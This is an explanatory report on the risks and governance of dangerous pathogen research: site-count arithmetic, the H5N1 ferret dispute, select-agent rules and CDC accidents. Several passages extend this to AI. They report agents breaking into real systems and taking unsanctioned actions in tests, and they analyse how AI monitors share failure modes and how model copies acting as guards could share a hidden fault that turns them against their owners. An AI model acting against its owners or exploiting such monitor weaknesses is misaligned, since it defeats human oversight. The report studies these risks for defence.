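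*n* × *r* < *p* × *e*

For example, let *p* be 2 percent, *e* one half and *r* 0.2 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The program removes a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack and each site adds 0.2 percent, so the program breaks even at five sites and adds more risk than it removes at six.

Releases and attacks rarely do equal harm, and the limit on sites is inversely proportional to the harm a release does relative to an attack. The same program could have up to 50 sites if a release does a tenth as much harm as an attack, but even one site is too many if the agent is contagious and a release would do ten times as much harm.

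A program can also grow too big while still doing more good than harm, because later sites usually help less than early ones. Suppose each new site adds 0.2 percentage points of risk a year and prevents a fifth of the attacks that the earlier sites would have missed. If the first site averts 0.4 points, the fourth averts just over 0.2 and the fifth only 0.16. The best number of sites is then four, but even eight are better than none. A government that asks only whether the whole program does more good than harm could therefore build twice as many sites as it should.

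The value of *e* depends on what else the money could buy. If training doctors and stockpiling antibiotics would prevent 40 percent of the harm at the same cost, a dangerous program that prevents 50 percent adds only 10 percentage points. In the original example, that lowers the limit from five sites to one.

Provoking rivals can cancel the program's benefit even if nothing is released. If the program makes rivals twice as likely to attack, *p* rises from 2 to 4 percent. Preventing half of those attacks brings the risk back to 2 percent, and the risk of releases adds to that.

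### Two estimates of the same risk

Scientists have tried to estimate *r* for a real kind of dangerous research, and their answers differed by a factor of about 40 million. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The work was meant to help protect against natural pandemics by showing how one might begin. It wasn't biodefense, but the same arithmetic applies.

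Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause in US funding for such experiments. They estimated the danger in four steps:

1. American laboratories with permission to handle select agents reported four infections at the second-highest safety level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
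2. An infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a global outbreak, which makes the yearly chance of a pandemic about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory.
3. A pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected.
4. Multiplying these figures gives between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

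Most of this 700-fold range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be. The paper also mistakenly gives the lowest death toll of a pandemic as 2 million. Its inputs imply about 17 million, and its final figure of 2,000 expected deaths requires a toll of about that size. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics review, later quoted the 2 million figure without comment.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) started from the same infection reports but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how each adjustment lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

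| Fouchier's adjustment | Basis | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| Counts infections per worker, and only those with viruses | None reported in 70,000 worker-years | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets and experienced staff working in pairs | Assumption | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 80% effectiveness | 5 |
| Treated staff shed less virus | Assumption, citing earlier studies | 100 |
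| Quarantine | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption | 2 |

Quarantine and reduced shedding together account for a factor of 10,000, so the dispute depends heavily on those two estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, argued that the clinical evidence supported a five- to eightfold reduction in shedding, not a hundredfold one. They also pointed out that quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine reduces the risk about ninefold, even if it works as well as Fouchier assumed for the other nine.

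The American reports included no viral infections, but the true rate could still plausibly have been close to the 0.2 percent Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. A common statistical rule is that if something has not happened in *N* trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*N*, which for 2,044 laboratory-years is 0.15 percent. Viruses had also infected workers in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan.

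The biggest problem is that Fouchier multiplied his factors together as if each precaution would fail for a separate reason. In all three accidents that the CDC had recently made public, staff had taken material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous flu virus. If someone made the same mistake with Fouchier's virus, it could defeat nearly every precaution in the table, because the people receiving the virus might have no airtight cabinet, vaccine or antiviral drugs, and no reason to go into quarantine.

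When a calculation gives an extremely small risk, the chance that the calculation itself is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01 percent a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a one-in-a-million risk per year, about 30,000 times his estimate.

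Fouchier was surely right that his laboratory was safer than average, though nobody knows by how much. A later assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific was closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's view than to his. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated that the yearly chance of an accident in this kind of research causing a pandemic was between 0.002 and 0.1 percent for the whole United States. Because that range covers every such laboratory in the country, it implies a lower risk for each one than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures do. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, which would double the total.

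Whether the experiments were worth doing also depends on their benefits. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so *p* is roughly 3 percent. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of *r* imply that one laboratory would have to prevent between 0.3 and 3 percent of natural pandemics to offset its own risk. No flu pandemic had ever been predicted from an animal strain, let alone prevented. CDC scientists said that mutations identified in ferret experiments had helped them decide when to send teams to Cambodia. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody could tell whether this had improved the decisions.

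They also noticed a tension in Fouchier's argument. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly among people, the experiments are safer, but their results are a worse guide to which natural viruses people should fear.

### When more guards make a site less secure

After the September 11 attacks, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

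Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's argument with the example of aircraft engines. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops. But each extra engine might also catch fire and bring the aircraft down, and at some point that danger outweighs the benefit. With guards, the corresponding danger is a malicious insider. If each guard has a 0.1 percent chance of being one, the chance that a force of *n* guards includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 9.5 percent for 100 guards and about 63 percent for 1,000.

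Sagan described two other ways extra guards can backfire. Guards may pay less attention because they expect a colleague to deal with any problem, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

The 0.1 percent is only illustrative, but guards do betray their employers. In one database, they committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. Guards may make up a large share of the workforce and have more opportunities to steal, so the figure doesn't show that they are less honest than other staff.

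A 63 percent chance of having a malicious guard also does not mean a 63 percent chance of disaster. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) argued that a larger force can be better at coping with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards would make little difference. A large force can also require two people to be present for every critical task. If 1,000 guards work in 500 fixed pairs, chosen at random, the chance that at least one pair consists of two malicious guards is only about 0.05 percent. That protection would be much weaker if one insider could recruit another or choose a partner.

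Bunn also showed how much Sagan's results depended on his assumptions. In one of Sagan's examples, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each added guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. At 5 percent, the force became almost perfectly effective and stayed that way. No public data showed which version was closer to reality. But Bunn agreed that hurried expansion is risky, because employers may cut back on training and background checks. He found some evidence that this had happened at American nuclear plants after 2001.

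Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found that hiring more guards first improved security and then reduced it. The simulation assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number grew. That assumption makes the result less surprising, but it also suggests expanding supervision along with the workforce as a remedy.

The same arithmetic applies to people with access to a dangerous AI model. If 3,000 people had access to Mythos soon after its launch, and each had the same illustrative 0.1 percent chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious user would be about 95 percent. Bunn's point about outnumbering the traitor applies less here, because a person with unsupervised access can misuse the model alone.

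Using AI agents as guards changes the calculation because copies of one model can share the same hidden fault. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that would make it act against its owners, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all thousand copies of it have that fault. With a thousand human guards who each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor would be 63 percent. A disaster is therefore less likely with the copies, but if the fault exists, pairing one copy with another offers little protection. In practice copies don't behave identically, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in only 9 of its 43 runs in the British test, so the actual risk lies somewhere between that of identical copies and that of independent guards.

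### Two monitors with the same weakness

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Safeguards that can fail this way protect less than the same number of independent ones. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, an attack gets past both only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, perhaps an excuse that both would believe. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper about protecting workers and equipment at the Large Hadron Collider, discusses this kind of calculation:

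chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *c* is the chance that the shared cause defeats both monitors, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. In the example, *c* is 5 percent. The other half of each monitor's misses fall among the remaining 95 percent of attacks, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. About 5.3 percent of attacks therefore get past both monitors, nearly all because of the shared cause. That is more than five times as many as would get past both if the monitors failed independently.

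Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would reduce the misses only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, and adding more like it would never bring them below 5 percent. Replacing the second monitor with one that is just as fallible but less similar to the first would help much more. If only a tenth of each monitor's misses had a shared cause, about 1.8 percent of attacks would get past both.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety measures that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many weaknesses are common to several of them.

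Shared errors are a practical concern for AI monitors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing models from different families did not remove the problem.

### Measurements and guesses for AI

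For AI, *r* is the easiest quantity to measure, at least if developers count test runs instead of sites. In July, Anthropic found that models had broken into real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That count is a minimum, since the fourth incident came to light later. In the British test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate about 1,900 times higher. The rates are not strictly comparable, since AISI had deliberately left internet access on and counted a wider range of actions, but they show that a developer can't simply use the release rate from someone else's test.

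Showing that a repair has worked takes a long time when releases are this rare. By the 3/*N* rule, Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below one in 23,500. It would also have to be sure of noticing every break-in.

Developers can measure how often a monitor misses attacks that they plant themselves. If they give the same attacks to two monitors, they can also measure how many misses the two share. They know much less about how often monitors miss real misbehavior. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of records of coding work over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is a good sign, but this comparison can't reveal cases that both the monitor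 and the employees missed.

The values of *p* and *e* are mostly guesses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked experts how AI would change one of them. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance an attack would succeed. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

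*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With better protection against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. This implies that the two measures together would prevent about two thirds of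 the risk (*e* ≈ 0.68). But most participants had not expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, and an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

The exact value of *p* hardly matters for those two measures because neither requires anyone to make or store a dangerous virus. When *r* is close to zero, a defense can be worth having even if attacks are very unlikely. Keeping an AI test off the internet also reduces *r*, though it makes the test somewhat less realistic, and a developer can justify it without knowing how many attacks the test will help prevent.

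Guesses matter much more when a test could cause a disaster. None of Anthropic's 141,006 runs caused one, but by the 3/*N* rule this shows only that disasters probably happen in fewer than one run in 47,000. If a disaster would do a million times as much harm as an ordinary break-in, even one disaster in a billion runs would do more harm on average than all the ordinary break-ins combined. No developer can run enough tests to rule out a rate that low.

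## Which controls on people, materials and sites made laboratories safer?

A defensive program becomes safer if it uses fewer sites or if each site becomes less likely to release something. The evidence is strongest for using fewer sites, the approach the World Health Organization (WHO) took with smallpox. It is next strongest for accident reporting, then for rules on storing and shipping dangerous germs, and weakest for checks on staff. This ranking is rough because governments usually imposed a control on every laboratory at once, which left no similar laboratories without it for comparison.

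### Smallpox: from dozens of laboratories to two

In the mid-1970s smallpox was disappearing, but dozens of laboratories still kept the virus. In 1976 WHO asked governments to find these laboratories, and asked the laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, a WHO resolution repeated the request in 1978 and exempted only the centers that collaborated with WHO. Birmingham's medical school was still working with the virus that summer, when Janet Parker caught smallpox. By the end of 1983 all known stocks were at two sites, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Moscow collection moved to VECTOR, in Siberia, in 1994.

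WHO also supervises the two sites. Its advisory committee, first convened in 1999, oversees all research with the live virus and controls who else may receive its DNA, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Inspectors visit each site every two years. They visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC the following spring, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*.

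Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. This record is stronger evidence of safety than it would be for most diseases, because smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so any case would point to a surviving stock of the virus and cause worldwide alarm. Consolidating stocks in fewer laboratories also reduces the expected number of accidents. If 50 laboratories are equally risky, closing 48 of them removes 96 percent of the expected accidents, even if the other two never improve. Better containment and the end of most smallpox research probably helped too, and the effects of these changes can't be separated.

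Consolidation works only for stocks that people know about. In July 2014, staff moving a Food and Drug Administration laboratory out of the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. WHO inspectors had never had a reason to look there. Tests at the CDC showed that two vials still held live virus, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

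Few other germs could be controlled the same way. Anthrax and plague still infect animals and people, so hospitals and veterinary laboratories keep finding them, and hundreds of sites have legitimate reasons to hold them.

### Registering, counting and shipping dangerous germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail, using a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious only when he phoned to complain that the vials were late. Police found them unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law had barred him from having the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

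Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to the first list of select agents. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they shipped or received any of the 42 agents on the list, but not if they only kept them. *Pathogen Security* explains that this gap mattered in 2001, when the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax and probably received an incomplete list. The 2002 law closed the gap by covering possession and use as well as transfers. It also added diseases of animals and crops, which the Department of Agriculture regulates with the CDC.

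The main controls on materials work as follows:

- Registration: a laboratory tells the government which agents it will hold, who will handle them, where and why. Inspectors visit before approving it, and it must renew its registration at least every three years.
- Inventories: the laboratory records the source, volume and number of vials of each stock and logs every vial added or removed. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes quarterly checks of the vials themselves.
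- Transfer approval: the sender needs permission before shipping an agent, and the recipient must be registered.
- Inspection: officials examine the rooms, records and safety plans, sometimes without warning.

Registration fixed the problem the FBI ran into in 2001. It may also have reduced the number of sites, because some laboratories seem to have given up agents they did not need. *Pathogen Security* reports more than 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, counted 230 at the end of 2024. The number of people with access fell from about 13,000 to 8,902 over the same period. Fewer sites and people should mean fewer accidents, although the rules may not be the main reason why both numbers fell.

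Transfer approval would have stopped Harris, since his home could not have passed as a registered laboratory. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories made 3,412 approved transfers and lost one sample, a fungus that the FBI believed a shipping company had accidentally destroyed. This is an excellent record, but there is no figure from before the rules to compare it with. The record also leaves out shipments that nobody thought needed approval, such as the live anthrax that Dugway shipped in the belief that it was dead.

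The case for inventories is weaker. Experts pointed out in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that counting vials would not reveal a thief who took only a trace. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. They later recovered one, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a vial. Inventories help laboratories find forgotten stocks, but they do little to stop a careful insider.

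A 2008 GAO comparison raises doubts about whether the rules were enough to secure a site. GAO checked the perimeter security of five laboratories at the highest safety level. Three had all or nearly all the protections it looked for, and those three had to meet extra requirements from the agencies that owned or controlled them. The other two had fewer protections, yet the CDC had approved them. The sample is very small, and GAO counted protections rather than thefts, but the comparison suggests that the best-protected sites were more secure because of the agencies' extra requirements.

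### The 2014 accidents at the CDC

The CDC helps run the select-agent program and also has laboratories that must follow its rules. One of them, the Bioterrorism Rapid Response and Advanced Technology Laboratory, helps other laboratories test for anthrax quickly and safely. The *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) describes how a scientist there prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, on June 5, 2014, to analyze with a rapid identification technology. Staff wrongly believed the anthrax was dead and took it out of high containment. The CDC also investigated its flu laboratory, which had contaminated a milder virus with H5N1 bird flu that spring.

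The select-agent rules had applied to both laboratories for years but did not prevent the accidents, which happened because staff mistook a dangerous sample for a safe one. Locks, clearances and vial counts are designed to prevent theft and unauthorized entry, not this kind of error.

Experts who advised GAO in 2017 thought the program had focused too much on security and too little on safety. Some said that inspectors had put too little emphasis on checking whether laboratory procedures were safe, and that this may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. Laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent time confirming that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. Program officials replied that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures. Officials at the Department of Agriculture added that it is much easier to check for a lock than to tell whether people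 work safely. They were probably right, but the easier checks addressed security breaches, which were rarer than accidents.

The program has since addressed the error more directly, with rules issued in January 2017 that require laboratories to validate the methods they use to kill dangerous germs. The effect will be hard to measure, because GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times such methods had failed between 2003 and 2015.

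GAO also criticized the program for not being independent enough. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture each have laboratories that the program inspects, so they agreed in 2012 that Agriculture would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would also lead inspections of Agriculture's. But Agriculture's inspectors led at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories later that year. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. In Great Britain, by contrast, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens.

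GAO reports that the program has now carried out all 11 of its recommendations, including firmer procedures to ensure that the two agencies lead inspections of each other's laboratories. This should make the inspections more credible. It is less clear that self-inspection caused the 2014 accidents, since Agriculture was already supposed to be leading inspections at the CDC. An outside inspector who spent the visit counting vials could have missed the same danger.

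### Why more accident reports can be good news

Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release can be a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, so most releases never leave the building.

Henkel and two CDC colleagues (2012) reviewed 727 reports from 2004 through 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) and *Pathogen Security*. The table compares their figures with the Federal Select Agent Program's for 2024.

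| | 2004–2010, total | 2004–2010, average per year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses reported | 88 | 13 | 9 |
| Releases reported | 639 | 91 | 273 |
| Infections or illnesses from releases | 11 | 1.6 | 0 |

Henkel and colleagues compared the infection rate they reported, 1.6 per 10,000 authorized workers, with the 16 to 22 work-related illnesses per 10,000 workers in scientific research and development generally. This comparison makes the laboratories look safer than it should, because their rate covers only infections from a short list of germs, while the general rate covers work-related illness of every kind.

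Yearly reports rose from 16 at the start of the period to 269 in 2010. The number of people with access stayed near 10,000, so accidents are unlikely to have become 17 times as common. Henkel and colleagues thought reports probably rose because officials had explained the reporting requirements better, especially in guidance issued in 2008.

Better reporting can make laboratories look less safe, as happened at the Army's infectious-disease institute. In 2010 the institute recorded six incidents in 11,011 entries to its highest-containment laboratories, a rate of about 0.05 percent. The next year it began counting pinholes and tears in workers' outer gloves, to find out which gloves were poor. The incident rate rose about fivefold, to 0.26 percent, while the number of possible exposures fell from three to one.

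Infections are a better measure of safety than incidents because they depend less on what staff consider worth reporting. The absence of illness in 2024 is therefore encouraging, but a single year proves little. Even if the average were still 1.6 infections a year, about one year in five would have none.

A laboratory that never reports an accident may be more worrying than one that reports often. The CDC asked the health department's inspector general to look into laboratories that had gone years without a report, because they might be hiding or overlooking accidents. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) covers 21 of them. Yet a year earlier the same office had suggested that the CDC consider past losses and releases when judging a laboratory's risk, which could discourage honest reporting. By 2020 the program was scoring laboratories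 on factors such as their size, the agents they held and their past violations, which seems a better choice.

Reporting also prompts laboratories to find and treat anyone exposed. In 2024, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment after releases. All but 69 worked at unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. Releases at unregistered laboratories exposed between four and five people on average, compared with about two at registered ones. The comparison isn't a fair test of the rules, since hospital staff usually don't learn what they were handling until afterward.

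Staff who do not trust their managers can use confidential hotlines. These have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015 and only one in 2024. Either few people see anything worth reporting or few are willing to use the hotlines.

Canada requires reports on a much wider range of germs. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports that 781 people were exposed in laboratories between 2016 and 2022, 25 of whom had confirmed or suspected infections. These figures show how much a regulator can miss by tracking only the agents that might make good weapons. Comparing them with American figures wouldn't reveal which country's laboratories are safer, because the American select-agent program doesn't count infections with most common germs.

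### Checks on people

Anyone who wants access to a select agent must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches electronic records for specific reasons to refuse. These include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use, a dishonorable discharge from the military and commitment to a mental institution. Approval lasts three years.

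In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, and six had criminal convictions. Four appealed, without success. (The figure of almost 4,000 people that members of Congress heard at the earlier House hearing was probably a count of one year's approvals, not of everyone with access.)

Nobody knows whether any of the 18 would have done harm. The check may also deter people who know they would fail. But it finds only what is in official records, and private psychiatric treatment usually isn't in them. Ivins, for example, kept his access to anthrax for more than four years after the program began. In one survey, 93.4 percent of researchers agreed that select agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. That is a sign that scientists accept the check, but they were no better placed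 than the FBI to know how many attacks it had prevented.

Since 2012 the government has imposed additional requirements for 13 agents it considers most dangerous if misused, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories must judge whether a person is suitable before granting access and keep reassessing them afterward. They must train staff every year to recognize and report suspicious behavior, and only people with specific approval may enter outside normal hours. These requirements closely address the warning signs that officials and colleagues missed in Ivins's case. Continuing assessment can also detect a crisis that begins after someone is hired, which a records check every three years might miss.

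There is very little evidence that any of these controls has prevented a theft. Program officials told GAO in 2017 that laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and they reported none in 2024. But deliberate misuse of laboratory stocks was already rare before 2001, so a period without thefts would be likely even if the controls did nothing. By the 3/*N* rule, 14 years without a theft is compatible with a true rate of about one every five years. The count would also exclude any thefts that nobody noticed.

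Continuing checks are still worth having for the most dangerous agents. Their results are almost impossible to measure, so the argument for them rests mostly on how much harm one successful attack could do and on the mistakes in Ivins's case.

### What the rules cost research

Some of the evidence about how the controls affected research includes a comparison group, which most of the evidence about safety lacks. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Elizabeth Casman and colleagues counted scientific papers per million dollars of research funding before and after the 2002 law. *Pathogen Security* gives their figures for two select agents and for the comparison, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover.

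| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

If anthrax and Ebola research had become more expensive only as fast as *Klebsiella* research, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars after 2002 instead of three, and Ebola research about nine instead of six.

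The rules probably caused only part of this difference. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money often spends it less efficiently. Animal studies in high-containment laboratories are also expensive with or without these rules. The total number of papers on both agents rose, so the law did not stop the research, though it may have made each result slower and costlier to get.

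In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 percent of researchers working with select agents said the rules governing them were affecting their collaborations, and about 40 percent said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Researchers interviewed by Casman's team said sending samples, particularly abroad, had become much slower.

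Some of the lost work may have been hard to replace. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections of microbes when the rules arrived, to avoid registering them. Nobody knows how many did, or how many of the collections would have closed anyway for lack of money. Although destroying an unneeded stock of anthrax makes a site safer, researchers may be left without a rare strain they need to develop a test or a vaccine.

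Casadevall and Relman also pointed out that someone with microbiological training could isolate many select agents from nature. Restricting laboratory stocks therefore protects the public most from germs that are extinct in the wild, like smallpox, or hard to find there. They and a federal advisory board objected to applying the same strict rules to every agent on the list. The government responded by reserving the toughest requirements for the most dangerous agents, but this gave only partial relief. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organizations had permission to work with at least one of those agents.

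## Who decided whether dangerous defensive research should be done at all?

The select-agent rules control who may hold a dangerous germ and how they must store it, but rarely settle whether an experiment is worth its risk. In the United States, the agency funding the work has mostly made that decision. Since 2011 the government has repeatedly tried to add a separate review before the work begins. The disputes have mainly been about research to prepare for natural pandemics, but the newest rules also cover biodefense.

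### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin were waiting to publish their ferret experiments with H5N1 bird flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had helped pay for both teams' work. The scientists defended it as preparation for a pandemic, arguing that health officials who knew the dangerous mutations could watch for them in birds.

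That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. At the end of March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The revisions had made it clearer that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and the members had heard more about how the results could help track the virus. Both papers were out in full by the end of June.

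Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organizers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. His complaint was hard to dismiss because NIH both ran the board and funded the research, but the revised papers did give members a legitimate reason to change their minds.

The board also gave its advice too late, because the viruses already existed when it saw the papers. Withholding the details could have made the viruses harder to copy, but it could not have stopped them from escaping.

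That same week, the government began moving the decision to an earlier stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a policy of March 29 required reviews of research that made certain agents deadlier or more transmissible. If milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it. Flu researchers had already voluntarily halted their H5N1 work, and resumed it in January 2013. The next month, the government introduced new requirements for funding experiments with H5N1 and 14 other agents, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013).

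### A pause and a panel

In October 2014, after the CDC's anthrax and flu accidents, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted a review framework. If a proposal NIH wanted to fund might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, NIH would refer it to a panel from across the department. The panel would weigh the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely. The White House had recommended such reviews to every relevant agency, but no other department set one up.

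GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025. Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), two of the first three projects had been subject to the 2014 pause, received approval to continue in 2018 and ended in 2019. The third received approval with extra precautions but eventually switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

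Prior review changed some experiments. GAO's account contradicts *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), which said that the panel had let almost all of them proceed without modification. Four projects are far too few to show whether the changes prevented an accident.

Review may also have changed experiments that never reached the panel. When NIH's infectious-disease institute told scientists that a proposal needed the panel's approval, the scientists could remove the risky part or submit a different proposal. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many did so. GAO asked the department to publish more about its reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

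Even specialists found the benefits hard to judge. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said this kind of research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. For two of the four projects, the panel decided that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same question, so it then had to decide whether the answer was worth the danger.

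### COVID-19 and the Wuhan grant

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and US intelligence agencies disagree about it. In a 2023 summary, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favored natural infection, a view they had held with low confidence in 2021. The FBI favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA, undecided in 2023, judged in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, also with low confidence. Low confidence means the information is thin, fragmentary or hard to corroborate.

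In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spread to people from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the information the group had asked for.

Even if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, gain-of-function research may not have been involved, since a worker could have caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a sample. One of GAO's eight experts considered it proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research caused the pandemic. The other seven could not name any outbreak that had definitely come from it.

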